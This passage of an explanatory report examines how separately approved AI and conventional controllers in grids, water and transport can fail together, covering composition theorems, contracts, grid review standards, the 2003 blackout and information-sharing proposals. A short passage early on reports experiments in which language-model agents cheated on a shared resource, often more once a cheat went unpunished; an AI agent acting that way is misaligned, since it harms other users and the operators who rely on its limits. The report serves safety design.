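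Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that diversity among agents can do harm. Seven agents running very small language models competed for a supply of one to six units. Diverse models overloaded the supply more often than identical agents when it could serve fewer than half of them, and less often when it could serve more than half. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging points should run identical cheap software. But the best-performing identical agents did not use their language models to decide. Each made an independent random choice, with a probability set to match the supply, so the result is better evidence for well-tuned randomness than for identical models.

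Quotas work best against slow depletion. In the energy reserve at a ratio of 1.2, a limit of about 2.3 kWh per household per night would have kept withdrawals within the fastest refill. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test this or any other remedy. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a related arrangement, in which a language model passes car-charging requests to a conventional optimiser that enforces a limit for the whole site. The system fully served seven charging sessions, but demand peaked at 17 kW under a 50 kW limit, so the optimiser never had to ration power. Given Vaid's results, a quota enforced by a meter or switch that the agent cannot override is probably safer than one written into the agent's instructions.

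Communication can help or hurt, depending on what the agents learn. When both servers worked normally, agents that could see how many requests each server had received all went to the larger one. The ten that failed then all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back. Agents without the figures finished sooner. During a recovery, though, agents could tell from the same kind of figures that the larger server was working again, and in one set of tests this cut Haiku's missed deadlines from 74% to 20%. In GovSim, communication was critical to the groups that managed to cooperate. Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent's warning cut the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18, but once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

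Prices let every agent learn about scarcity without communicating with the others. But because prices are a shared signal, they can also cause the swings described earlier for real-time electricity markets. The road experiment gives some indirect evidence about the effect of prices, since travel times also rise with demand. Agents that knew only their own past trips swung together from one road to the other and averaged 96 minutes. Publishing the previous day's times for both roads reduced the average to 71 minutes, still well above the ideal 60.

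Sending different messages to different agents worked better than sending them all the same one. In groups of 20, the average trip took 65 minutes when five agents received the warning and the other 15 received travel times, compared with 71 minutes when all received travel times and 95 when all received the warning. An electricity retailer could try something similar by starting the cheap period at different times for different households. The best split in the experiment depended on how strongly agents reacted to each message, so the retailer would have to measure those reactions, and do so again whenever a supplier changed its model.

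## Testing and approving controllers in combination

The Dutch battery controllers did well in separate tests, but those tests left out the other controllers' reactions, and the controllers failed when three of them ran together. To approve a combination, a reviewer needs either access to the other controllers or firm guarantees about how they will behave.

### What the non-compositionality theorem proves

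Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, published a proof in March that two AI agents can each be unable to reach a forbidden result and still reach it together. Spera describes each agent by its capabilities, the things it can do, and adds rules for which capabilities produce others. The example behind the proof has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule:

u₁ and u₂ together produce f.

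Only f is forbidden. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ cannot use the rule, so each passes a safety check. Together the two agents have both capabilities, so the rule applies and they reach f. In the earlier loop through the water supply, u₁ could be the ability to disconnect a pumping station, u₂ the ability to drain a power station's water tank, and f a power station without cooling water.

The theorem proves that two safe agents can be unsafe together, but it does not show how common such pairs are. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, since logicians and security researchers already knew of similar cases. The paper's stated contribution is applying it to AI agents. Of 900 recorded software tasks from two public collections, 42.6% included at least one step that needed several capabilities at once, but that figure includes harmless steps as well as dangerous ones.

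The theorem also does not prove that physical controllers will cascade, because Spera's model has no quantities, delays or feedback. Suppose two controllers each subtract 1.2x from a voltage error x. They have exactly the same capability, so combining them adds no new one. The pair would count as safe in the model, even though their combined corrections would make the error grow at every step.

Safety checks on single components can sometimes be enough, so Spera's further conclusion that they never can be, however carefully people design the components, is too strong. In the example, banning u₁ for every agent would make all combinations safe, and a reviewer could enforce the ban one agent at a time. Passivity works in a similar way for physical devices. However, such a ban also rules out harmless uses of u₁. The theorem shows that a weaker check, which covers only what a single agent could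 reach by itself, is not enough.

Spera proposes listing the smallest unsafe sets of capabilities for groups of agents. A group is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include one of these sets, so checking a new group is quick. Compiling the list can take impractically long for a large system, and the list can include a combination only if somebody has written down the rule for it. If nobody knows that a district's pumps supply a power station, the list will not include cutting off those pumps.

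### A contract between a grid operator and a water utility

Engineers can approve controllers separately if each approval comes with conditions. Under an assume-guarantee contract, a controller must keep its behaviour within stated bounds as long as its inputs stay within other stated bounds. In 1983, Cliff Jones developed an early form of this idea for interacting computer programs.

Suppose a grid operator makes such a contract with the water utility that supplies one of its power stations. The figures are invented.

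| | Assumes | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | The power station has cooling water, and the pumps draw at most 12 MW | Power cuts at the pumping station last at most 6 hours, with at least 12 hours of power between them |
| Water utility | Power cuts last at most 6 hours, with at least 12 hours of power between them | The power station has cooling water, and the pumps draw at most 12 MW |

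The power station's tank holds 12 hours of water, and in normal operation the utility's controller keeps at least 8 hours in it. A 6-hour cut leaves 2 hours. At full speed, the pumps deliver one and a half times as much water as the power station uses, so 12 hours of pumping adds 6 hours of water and brings the tank back to 8. The utility can therefore keep its promise through any number of cuts.

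Each side's promise assumes that the other side will keep its own. This circular reasoning doesn't prove that either promise will hold, because both could fail at the same time. The tank solves this problem by giving the power station at least 8 hours of water from the start of a power cut, whatever the grid operator does. The grid operator can therefore rely on the station for the full 6 hours it has to restore power to the pumps.

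Suppose the grid operator cuts off the pumps for 5 hours, restores them for 3 and cuts them off for another 5. Both cuts are short enough, but the gap between them is far below 12 hours. The tank falls from 8 hours of supply to 3, recovers to 4.5 and runs dry half an hour before the power returns. The grid operator then loses a power station during a shortage. A test that checked only the length of each cut would have missed this failure.

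With the contract, the utility could detect the breach as soon as the second cut began, 4.5 hours before the water ran out, but the contract did not prevent the failure.

A missing assumption is harder to detect. In a heatwave, the power station might use water one and a half times as fast as usual. An 8-hour supply would then last 5 hours and 20 minutes, and a 6-hour cut would empty the tank even though both sides had kept every written term.

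Guarantees about learned controllers are less certain, because no finite set of tests can show that such a controller will always keep 8 hours of water in the tank. The utility could instead install a fixed switch that the controller cannot override, which would start the pumps when the water falls to that level. The controller could then use only the top third of the tank to take advantage of cheap electricity.

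### How North America reviews automatic grid schemes

NERC's standard PRC-012 already requires reviewers to check how some automatic controllers affect others. It covers remedial action schemes, which change the grid automatically after a particular event. For example, a group of power stations might send its output over two lines, neither of which can carry all of it. If one line fails, the scheme reduces generation before the other line overloads. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) contains the requirements, and FERC approved them in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017).

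| Check | Who is responsible | When |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a new or changed scheme | Reliability coordinator | Before it starts, normally within four months of receiving the documents |
| Evaluation of the scheme on the wider grid | Planning coordinator | At least every five years |
| Analysis after the scheme acts, or fails to act | Owner | Normally within 120 days |
| Test that the scheme works | Owner | At least every six years, or twelve for schemes with limited impact |

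NERC gave the first review to the reliability coordinator because the coordinator has the widest view of the grid and is less likely to have a stake in the scheme. The coordinator checks for harmful interactions with other schemes and with protection and control systems. For most schemes, it also checks that one malfunctioning component cannot start a cascade. The owner cannot put the scheme into service until the coordinator approves it.

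The planning coordinator later repeats the interaction check using models of the connected transmission system. Texas RE (2025), which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, listed 1 January 2026 as the date for first performing this check, so planning coordinators have little experience with it yet.

Owners need a new review if they change a scheme's logic, its actions, the conditions it monitors or its level of redundancy, or if they replace hardware with something that works differently. They can adjust a threshold without one. In one of NERC's examples, a scheme sheds load when the current on a line passes 1,000 amps, and the owner may raise that threshold to 1,100.

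That distinction suits fixed rules better than learned ones. The definition doesn't settle whether retraining a neural network is an adjustment or a change to its logic. An owner could argue that it is only an adjustment, since almost all of the network's behaviour depends on numerical settings, but a regulator could disagree.

PRC-012 also covers only the power system. It applies to grid coordinators and to owners of transmission, generation and distribution equipment. A water utility could therefore install a new pump controller without review under the standard, even if the pumps supplied a power station.

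### Testing controllers whose code is secret

High-voltage direct-current (HVDC) links carry power over long distances and under the sea. The converter stations that connect them to the ordinary grid run control software that each manufacturer keeps secret. This software is conventional, but testing it raises much the same problem as testing separately owned AI controllers would.

*Assessment of interoperability in multi-vendor VSC-HVDC systems* (Despouys, Burgos and colleagues) describes a European project that began in 2014. Three manufacturers built converter models to the same specification, and grid operators and universities tested them without being able to see their contents. They first ran 39 tests on each model alone. The models passed between 74% and 87% of these, so the joint tests used only conditions that all three could handle.

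The testers then simulated about 1,100 cases on five network layouts. They counted a problem only if the same case worked with each manufacturer's converters alone but performed worse with a mixture. They found problems in 15% of the cases, or about 165. This is strong evidence that separate tests miss problems, but it is not an estimate of how many real links would fail, because the testers chose the cases for variety.

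The difficult cases were hard to predict. Some complicated networks worked well, while some simple and stable ones had problems when particular manufacturers were paired. Some advanced control features worked smoothly only when every station had them.

The testers found these problems despite the secrecy, but secrecy made repairs harder. They could not share one manufacturer's details with another without consent, and at the time of the paper they had solved few of the problems.

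InterOPERA, an EU-funded project, is trying to turn such tests into a standard process. It runs from January 2023 to April 2027, according to EMTP's *InterOPERA Enabling Interoperability of Multi‑Terminal Multi‑Vendor HVDC Grids*. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* lists four HVDC manufacturers, eight transmission operators, two wind turbine manufacturers and three wind farm developers among the participants. The main test network has three 2-gigawatt converter stations, along with wind farms, switching stations and a central controller.

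*Testing models and physical C&P replicas prior to interaction studies* (Bonnet, Bakhshi-Jafarabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven manufacturers supplied control software in compiled form, which competitors cannot easily read. Laboratories at the French grid operator RTE and at TU Delft combined the software in two simulation programs without numerical conflicts, which made the first joint interaction tests possible. Tests with copies of the physical control equipment are less advanced. Each manufacturer's equipment works by itself in the real-time simulators, but it is difficult to run several manufacturers' equipment together fast enough.

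Generic models are a poor substitute for the real software. In *Modelling and Coordination of Dynamic Braking Systems for Multi-vendor Multi-terminal HVDC Grids*, Pouget, Krajisnik and colleagues report that simple generic models of dynamic braking systems, which burn off surplus energy during a fault, work well for a link with two ends but can behave unrealistically in a network with more than two.

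InterOPERA's planned process covers replacing models during a project's life, according to CORDIS's *Enabling interoperability of multi-vendor HVDC grids*, but the description sets no interval for repeating the tests, whereas PRC-012 has a five-year cycle. *Interaction studies and model requirements* (2025), from the German transmission operators' information site, notes that typical studies have covered only small, isolated parts of the grid.

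*An Architecture for a Multi-Vendor VSC-HVDC Station* (Jahn, Nahalparvari and colleagues, 2022) proposes a compromise in which manufacturers would open the software that governs a station's behaviour towards the grid but keep the converter's internal controls secret. Testers could then look for the cause of a problem and perhaps fix it. Opening the software would help less if it were a neural network, because even the developer may be unable to explain a particular action. In that case, running the actual model in many joint tests would matter more than reading it.

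### Staged tests for groups of AI agents

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend that organisations increase the possible harm from a test only gradually. Their report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, sets out four stages:

1. Simple simulations that reveal how the agents interact.
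2. Tests under realistic conditions, isolated from the real system.
3. A small pilot with extra human supervision.
4. Full use with monitoring.

In one invented scenario, an agent managing the grid during a power outage tells an agent that writes public announcements that a substation is "stable". The grid agent means that the substation is no longer about to fail, although it cannot yet carry its full load. The second agent takes "stable" to mean that the repair is complete and tells residents to use power normally. Demand surges and causes a worse blackout.

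To test for this, Reid and colleagues suggest using another language model to search the agents' messages for ambiguous words. Testers would also vary the wording and length of messages, count how often the announcement agent asks for clarification, and check whether unclear terms precede simulated blackouts. These tests are sensible when one organisation runs both agents and can read everything they write. Their report covers only that situation and leaves separately managed agents to future work. A grid controller and a pump controller may exchange no messages and still affect each other through voltage or price.

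An infrastructure pilot can also miss instability that appears only when more controllers are added. Six controllers that each subtract 0.3x are stable together but seven are not, so a pilot with six would not reveal the instability. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that close supervision during a pilot can hide coordination problems.

Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor to allow for differences from the real world. This does not help if the simulation produced no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero. Even 1,000 independent runs without a failure are compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Their advice for rare failures is more useful here than the safety factor. They recommend deliberately stressing the system, for example with contradictory instructions, broken communication or a faulty agent.

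### Simulating power, water and transport together

A joint simulator could reveal links that do not appear in any message. It usually connects a separate program for each system, and the programs exchange values at set times. For example, the grid program might output whether a pumping station has power, the water program the level in the tank, and the transport program the arrival time of a fuel truck. HELICS, open-source software that US national laboratories developed for energy systems, connects simulators in this way.

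The systems run at very different speeds. Detailed converter simulations often use steps of about 50 microseconds, whereas the earlier loop through fuel and water took 36 hours to return to the grid. Simulating the whole loop at that step size would take about 2.6 billion steps. It is more practical to simulate the slow systems first and then simulate the grid in detail only when it is under stress, though this could miss a fast failure at a time that looked calm.

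Connecting the programs can also create errors. If each program uses the values the others sent at the last exchange, the simulation contains a delay that the real system may not have. For example, two controllers that each subtract 0.8x are stable when their measurements are current but unstable when the measurements are one step old, so a joint simulation could predict a collapse that would never happen in the real system.

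Current research often covers only some of the coupled systems. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (Ganbold, Webster and Roy, 2026) used US outage records from 2015 to 2023 to choose realistic starting failures, then simulated how these spread between power and communication networks. In the high-impact scenarios, communication equipment failed at 2.5 times the rate of power nodes. The simulation did not include water or transport, or test any operator's controller. Its starting failures would still be useful in an approval test, because storms do not hit equipment at random.

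### More controllers and newer versions

Twenty controllers form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million groups of two or more. Testing only the pairs is not enough, because any two of the seven 0.3x controllers are stable together, so pair tests would miss an instability that appears only in a larger group.

In Spera's model, one test of all 20 controllers would cover every smaller group, since removing a capability cannot make a safe group unsafe. This is not always true of physical systems. The Texas wind farms ran normally on the intact grid but oscillated when one line was out of service. A reviewer could test all 20 controllers together, then again with each one missing and with each pair missing. That takes 211 runs per scenario, which is manageable in simulation, but it would miss a failure that occurs only when three controllers are missing.

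Updates are a bigger obstacle. Suppose each of the 20 controllers is updated every three months. During a four-month review of one controller, the other 19 would receive about 25 updates, so the approval would apply to a combination that no longer existed. Even a small update can matter. Reid and colleagues advise treating an agent with a reworded prompt or a new software tool as a different agent for testing purposes.

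Operators could agree to update their controllers on the same few dates each year and run a joint test before each date. Urgent security fixes could not wait for those dates, so some versions would still run together before anyone had tested the combination.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or would endanger people or property if it failed. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems until 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported that month.

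The supplier must manage the system's risks throughout its life, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The operator must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Suppliers of infrastructure systems generally assess their own compliance, without an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning, changes that the supplier planned and documented in advance do not.

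The Act only partly covers interaction. The documentation must describe how the system interacts with other AI systems, where applicable. The robustness requirement also applies to errors that arise from interacting with other systems. Once the system is in use, the supplier must analyse its interaction with other AI systems "where relevant".

But these duties apply to one system at a time. The Act does not require two operators to test their controllers together, make anyone responsible for approving the combination, or entitle a supplier to access another company's model. A pump controller that buys cheap electricity might not count as a safety component.

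A 2016 European regulation goes further for high-voltage direct-current (HVDC) links. ENTSO-E's *Standardized control interface* (2020) explains that everyone the grid operator identifies as involved must contribute to interaction studies and supply the data and models those studies reasonably need. The regulation covers only HVDC systems and the wind farms that connect through them, so it does not entitle a grid operator to demand a model of a water utility's pumps.

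## Sharing information and authority across operators

A grid operator with no right to a model of a water utility's pumps knows what it lacks, but operators can also lack information without realising that others have it. On 14 August 2003, several organisations in the US Midwest each had some of the signs that the grid around Cleveland was failing, and none realised how much the others could have told it. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, some for four days, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The failure involved people and conventional software, not AI.

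### An hour in Ohio

FirstEnergy, a utility company, ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Its reliability coordinator was MISO, the same organisation that cut power flows to a neighbour during the Texas crisis of 2021.

- 14:14: The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working, and nobody there noticed.
- 15:05: A 345 kV line touched a tree and disconnected.
- 15:32: A second line touched a tree and disconnected.
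- 15:41: So did a third.
- 16:05:57: A relay disconnected a fourth line, Sammis-Star, and the uncontrolled cascade began.
- 16:10:36 to 16:10:45: Lines in Michigan disconnected, Ohio separated from Pennsylvania, and the Northeast lost its connection to the rest of the eastern grid.

The task force blamed the first three line failures on trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. The lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so overloading did not cause them to fail. The blackout started with a common cause and turned into a cascade as each lost line pushed more power onto the rest.

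At 15:05 the grid could still have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 elements. After such a loss, operators had 30 minutes to prepare for the next one. FirstEnergy's second line failed 26 minutes after the first, and its operators had not begun to prepare because they did not know that the first had failed. Their alarms had stopped working, so their screens looked nearly normal. The company's computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 without knowing that the alarms had failed, and the control room did not tell them until 15:42. An AI controller that treats the absence of alarms as evidence of a healthy grid could make the same mistake.

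Between them, the organisations involved had most of the necessary information by 15:35.

| Organisation | What it had | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | Calls from neighbours, a nuclear plant and its own staff about possible line trips | The loss of its first two lines |
| MISO | Data showing that circuit breakers had opened | That the open breakers meant a lost line |
| AEP, a neighbouring utility | An overload on the third line | The loss of the second line three minutes earlier |
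| PJM, AEP's coordinator | The same overload, and the status of a line that MISO's software needed | The losses inside FirstEnergy's grid that had caused it |

AEP asked PJM to arrange a 350 MW cut in scheduled power trades. Such cuts usually took 30 to 60 minutes to take effect. The third line failed six minutes after the request, while AEP and PJM were still discussing the options.

That left operators 24 minutes to shed load. The task force's simulations indicated that cutting 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed would have prevented the wider blackout. This was about 22% of the area's demand, but only 2.4% of the 61,800 MW that customers eventually lost. Operators at all four organisations had the authority to take emergency action, but none did, because they did not know or understand enough about the state of the grid.

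MISO had less authority than it should have had because FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that other transmission owners had with MISO. The task force thought MISO should have issued orders anyway, but even with a signed agreement, MISO would not have known what to order.

The Sammis-Star line had no fault when it disconnected. Its backup relay divided voltage by current to detect short circuits farther down the line, because a short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current. A heavy overload at low voltage also lowers this ratio. With voltage 10% below normal and current 20% above the line's rating, the ratio is 25% lower than at normal voltage and full rating. The overload registered as a distant fault, so the relay disconnected the line. Similar false readings then disconnected other lines as the power shifted. Water pumps also stopped in Cleveland and Detroit, and residents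 had to boil their tap water.

### What a state estimator does

MISO had software called a state estimator that could have shown the danger. It uses a model of which lines are connected to calculate the voltages and power flows that best fit thousands of measurements. Operators need it because meters have small errors and don't cover the whole grid.

Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two take it out. The meters read 500 MW in, and 310 and 205 MW out, which cannot all be right. If the meters are equally reliable and losses are negligible, the best fit changes each reading by 5 MW, to 505 in and 305 and 200 out. For a whole grid, the software looks for the state x that minimises

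Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is what that meter should read if the state is x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. A second program then removes each line from the result in turn and calculates whether the others would overload.

The method depends on the model including the right lines. Suppose a line has tripped but is still in the model. The software calculates from the voltages at the line's ends that it should carry 300 MW, but the meters read zero. Small corrections can't reconcile the two values, so the software finds no acceptable solution.

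This happened to MISO twice that day. An analyst fixed the first mismatch soon after midday but forgot to switch the five-minute automatic runs back on. By the time MISO discovered this, another line had tripped in PJM's area, and the software failed again. MISO phoned PJM at 15:31 and had confirmation within about two minutes. It got a usable result at 15:41, about 36 minutes after FirstEnergy lost its first line and just as the third one failed.

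Even a working state estimator would not show the loops between sectors. It represents a pumping station as electrical demand, with no record of the power station that needs the water or how full the tank is. It would also show what an AI controller is doing now, but not what the controller will do when the voltage falls.

### Compulsory rules and better measurements

In 2003 NERC's reliability rules were voluntary, so it could not penalise any of the seven violations it found. The task force's first recommendation was to make the rules compulsory, and Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The first 83 standards became enforceable in the United States in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

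More than a dozen reliability coordinators now cover the United States and Canada. Grid companies must give them the data they request, and must follow their instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal limits. Several rules directly address the failures in Ohio. A coordinator must have an assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and control rooms must have a separate monitor that warns them if the alarm software stops.

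Compulsory rules have not solved the whole problem. On 8 September 2011, the loss of a single line in Arizona started a cascade that blacked out about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. FERC and NERC found that operators still did not know enough about conditions on their neighbours' grids.

Since July 2022, regional coordination centres in Europe have combined national operators' grid models, looked for overloads that cross borders and proposed remedies in advance. National operators must carry out some of these remedies unless doing so would breach their own security limits. But the national operators still run the grid in real time, so the centres cannot order load shedding during an emergency, as a North American coordinator can.

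Synchronised measurements help both systems. A phasor measurement unit records voltage and its position in the alternating-current cycle, typically 30 or 60 times a second in North America, with a time stamp from satellite signals. Conventional grid data arrive every few seconds and often lack a common clock. With synchronised data an operator can compare the positions at two distant points, and the angle between them indicates how hard the grid is working to move power from one to the other:

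P = (V² / X) · sin δ

P is the power, V the voltage at both ends, X the combined reactance of the lines (roughly, their opposition to alternating current) and δ the angle. Suppose three identical lines carry a fixed amount of power at an angle of 10 degrees. The angle grows to 15 degrees if one line fails and to 31 degrees if a second fails. An operator watching only the two ends would see that something was badly wrong, even if no reports about the lines arrived.

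These units do not cover everything, as the missing plant records after the Iberian blackout showed. People also coordinate too slowly to stop some failures. They could have coordinated in time in Ohio, where an hour passed between the first line trip and the cascade. In Spain the final collapse took seconds, so any useful order would have had to come beforehand, as a limit or a setting.

### Where a coordinator's authority stops

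A reliability coordinator can order a power station to raise its output but cannot order a pipeline to deliver the gas. Since 2013 FERC has allowed pipelines and grid operators to exchange confidential operating information, but the exchange is voluntary. The reforms after 2021 did not change this division of authority.

Water has no equivalent of a reliability coordinator. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so. They do not submit the assessment itself, so a water utility could know that it depends on one substation without anyone else knowing. In transport, officials can relax the limits on drivers' hours to keep fuel moving, but a grid coordinator cannot send a fuel truck to a particular pumping station.

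The coordinator has even less authority over AI vendors. A grid company answers to NERC for its own equipment, but NERC's standards do not bind the company that trained the model. The US government also does not class the AI sector as critical infrastructure. *The Invisible Backbone*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this leaves the sector without the usual arrangements for sharing information and mapping assets. The group wants the cybersecurity agency CISA to lead the sector's security work. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes a bureaucratic obstacle, since the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. Designation would bring federal resources and a place to exchange information, but it would not by itself let anyone stop a model update.

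For now, cooperation between operators is mostly advisory. *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that experts urged AI developers and infrastructure companies to work together more closely. According to Utility Dive, the US government and several allies have published guidance for operators that use AI in physical systems, which covers risk awareness, deciding whether AI is needed, governance of models and fail-safes. An operator could follow all of this guidance without knowing anything about a neighbouring operator's controller.

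### Proposals for closing the gap

In their agenda for the Carnegie Endowment, published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues argue largely from timing. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to repeat this pattern with higher stakes, and want safeguards in place before operators depend on AI so heavily that changing course becomes too expensive. They address governments, companies and non-governmental bodies. As a think tank, Carnegie cannot require any of these to share data, so the proposals would need the backing of legislation, a regulator or a contract.

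The following table sets out what more specific schemes would involve. The last two rows describe possible designs rather than existing programmes.

| Scheme | What would flow | To whom | Who could order action |
|---|---|---|---|
| National observatory | Weak points and concentrations of risk across sectors | CISA's National Risk Management Center | Nobody, without new legal powers |
| Energy Department modelling | Links between the grid and other systems | National laboratories and emergency planners | The energy secretary in an emergency, mainly over electricity |
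| AI register | Which models utilities run, and for what | A utility regulator | The regulator, over the companies it regulates |
| Notice of model updates | Version, date, expected change in behaviour, test results | The reliability coordinator and affected neighbours | The coordinator, if the rules let it delay an update |
| Shared incident reports | What each controller measured and did, and when | An independent investigator, then other operators | Regulators, after the event |

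PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024) proposed the observatory. PCAST, which advised President Biden on science and technology, wanted the government to know the country's weaknesses better than its adversaries did. It also recommended that each sector define the minimum service it must keep delivering when things go wrong. This second recommendation is at least as useful for coupled controllers, because the grid operator could plan around a stated minimum for cooling water. Biden left office eleven months after the report, and CISA does not appear to have built the observatory.

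Parts of the analysis exist elsewhere. The Energy Department's Argonne National Laboratory assesses how the grid supports and relies on water, wastewater, communications and transport, according to its *Enhancing the Reliability, Resilience and Adaptability of America’s Electric Grid*. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reported in November that department officials also use AI to model such dependencies. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes a test bed, launched by the department and the laboratory in April, for AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management.

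The Department of Energy's main programme on AI in energy security aims to defend against attacks that use AI, use AI for defence, and protect the sector's own AI from attack. The department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* lists utilities, universities and national laboratories as partners. All three aims concern security, so a failure in which two uncompromised controllers overcorrect the same voltage would not fit well under any of them.

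New York has gone furthest in creating a register of utilities' AI use. On 17 September 2026, its Public Service Commission began an inquiry into how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Utilities must report twice a year on how they use AI and whether the models are generative or more traditional, and the first filings were due within 60 days (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). National Grid, one of the utilities, said it would provide the inventory.

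One regulator asking three sectors the same question is an advance, but the commission's reach has gaps. It regulates private water companies but not New York City's municipal water system. The AI uses that *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions are inspections, outage modelling and customer service, none of which involves direct control of the grid.

A register meant to prevent cascades would also need to list the exact model version, what equipment it can control without approval, how much power that equipment draws or supplies, and what happens if the model stops. A coordinator could then add up how much power a shared fault could affect. Suppose the same version controls 400 MW of grid batteries, 60 MW of water pumps and 900 MW of car chargers, all with different owners. A bad instruction could shift 1,360 MW at once. If the grid keeps reserves for the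 loss of its largest power station, at 1,000 MW, the shared model is a bigger single risk than any machine on the system, and no owner could have discovered this alone.

The 20 controllers in the earlier example would receive about 40 updates between half-yearly filings, so the register also needs notices of updates. Coordinators already review planned outages of lines and power stations in advance, and they could treat large model updates similarly. The owner would say what was changing and when, and the coordinator could ask for another date if a neighbour was updating at the same time. Owners would install urgent security fixes without waiting for review and give notice afterwards.

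Notices would also help catch faults that a small trial misses, such as the charging update that starts every car ten minutes early. If the notice stated the new start time, the grid operator could estimate the effect across the whole fleet before the supplier released the update. This works only if the owner knows about the update. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can change it without telling the utility, so the contract would have to require a fixed version. North American security rules already require grid companies to plan for vendors to disclose security incidents and known vulnerabilities, but not changes in a model's behaviour.

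The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires important energy, water and transport operators to notify a national authority within 24 hours of a significant disruption. The EU AI Act gives AI suppliers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Both thresholds would exclude most near misses, such as an oscillation that died out. Aviation is better at collecting reports of near misses. NASA has taken confidential reports from US pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and removes the names before sharing them. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days.

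To investigate a failure involving two companies' controllers, an investigator would usually need both companies' records on a common clock, including the measurements each controller had received and the model version it was running. Most utilities would need better logging of their AI systems before a shared database could help.

### Secrecy, pooled data and liability

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information confidential, but these are stronger objections to publishing it than to letting a coordinator collect it. A battery owner's planned actions reveal its trading strategy, and competitors that exchange such plans could end up fixing prices. A coordinator could find controllers that share a software version without seeing the code or even the vendor's name. Each vendor could assign every version a random ID, and the coordinator could add up the megawatts under each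 ID. Another precedent is FERC's rule for gas and electricity companies, which bars recipients of confidential operating data from passing them to affiliates or outsiders.

Security is a harder problem, because a complete list of the compressors, pumps and substations whose loss would start a loop would also be a list of targets for an attacker. PCAST warned that an attacker can hit an immense number of digital systems at once. Owners could reduce the danger by keeping their detailed maps private and sharing only answers to specific questions. Before shedding a circuit, a grid operator could ask the water and gas companies whether it feeds anything that a power station will need within 24 hours, and get a yes or no. Someone who could ask unlimited questions would eventually rebuild the map, so the companies would have to limit and record the queries. The operator has to get the answers before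 an emergency, because there is no time to ask when frequency is falling.

Liability could discourage sharing even where secrecy and security concerns do not. A utility that receives a warning about a neighbour's controller may find it harder to argue later that it could not have known of the risk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave legal protection to US companies that shared information about cyber threats, which do not include faults such as a badly tuned pump controller.

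If a coordinator orders a delay to an update and the old version then fails, the vendor, the utility and the coordinator could each blame the others. In 2023 the Supreme Court of Texas ruled that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which shields it from most lawsuits over its decisions in the 2021 storm. Immunity lets a coordinator act quickly on incomplete information, but people harmed by a bad order may have nobody to sue. A coordinator with power over several sectors would therefore need some other check, such as a compulsory public investigation.

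### If the coordinator is wrong or unavailable

A central coordinator can become a single point of failure. MISO's state estimator was meant to protect a large region, but outdated data on one transmission line was enough to disable it. A coordinator that directed the power grid, water pumps and fuel deliveries could spread a mistake to all three with one instruction.

A second coordinator helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are unavailable 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If they run the same software and it fails 0.5% of the time, both are unavailable for at least 44 hours a year. Neighbouring coordinators could instead each model the other's border area using different software. Any disagreement between their results would also give them a reason to phone each other.

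The Polish grid simulations suggest that equipment should be able to keep working when it loses contact with the centre. Equipment also needs a separate safeguard against wrong instructions. The existing rule for North American grid companies is a good model because it lets them refuse an order that would break their safety or equipment limits. A water utility could build the same refusal into its pumps. The fixed switch that keeps eight hours of water in the power station's tank would then override the coordinator as well as the utility's own controller.

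## Limiting a cascade that has started

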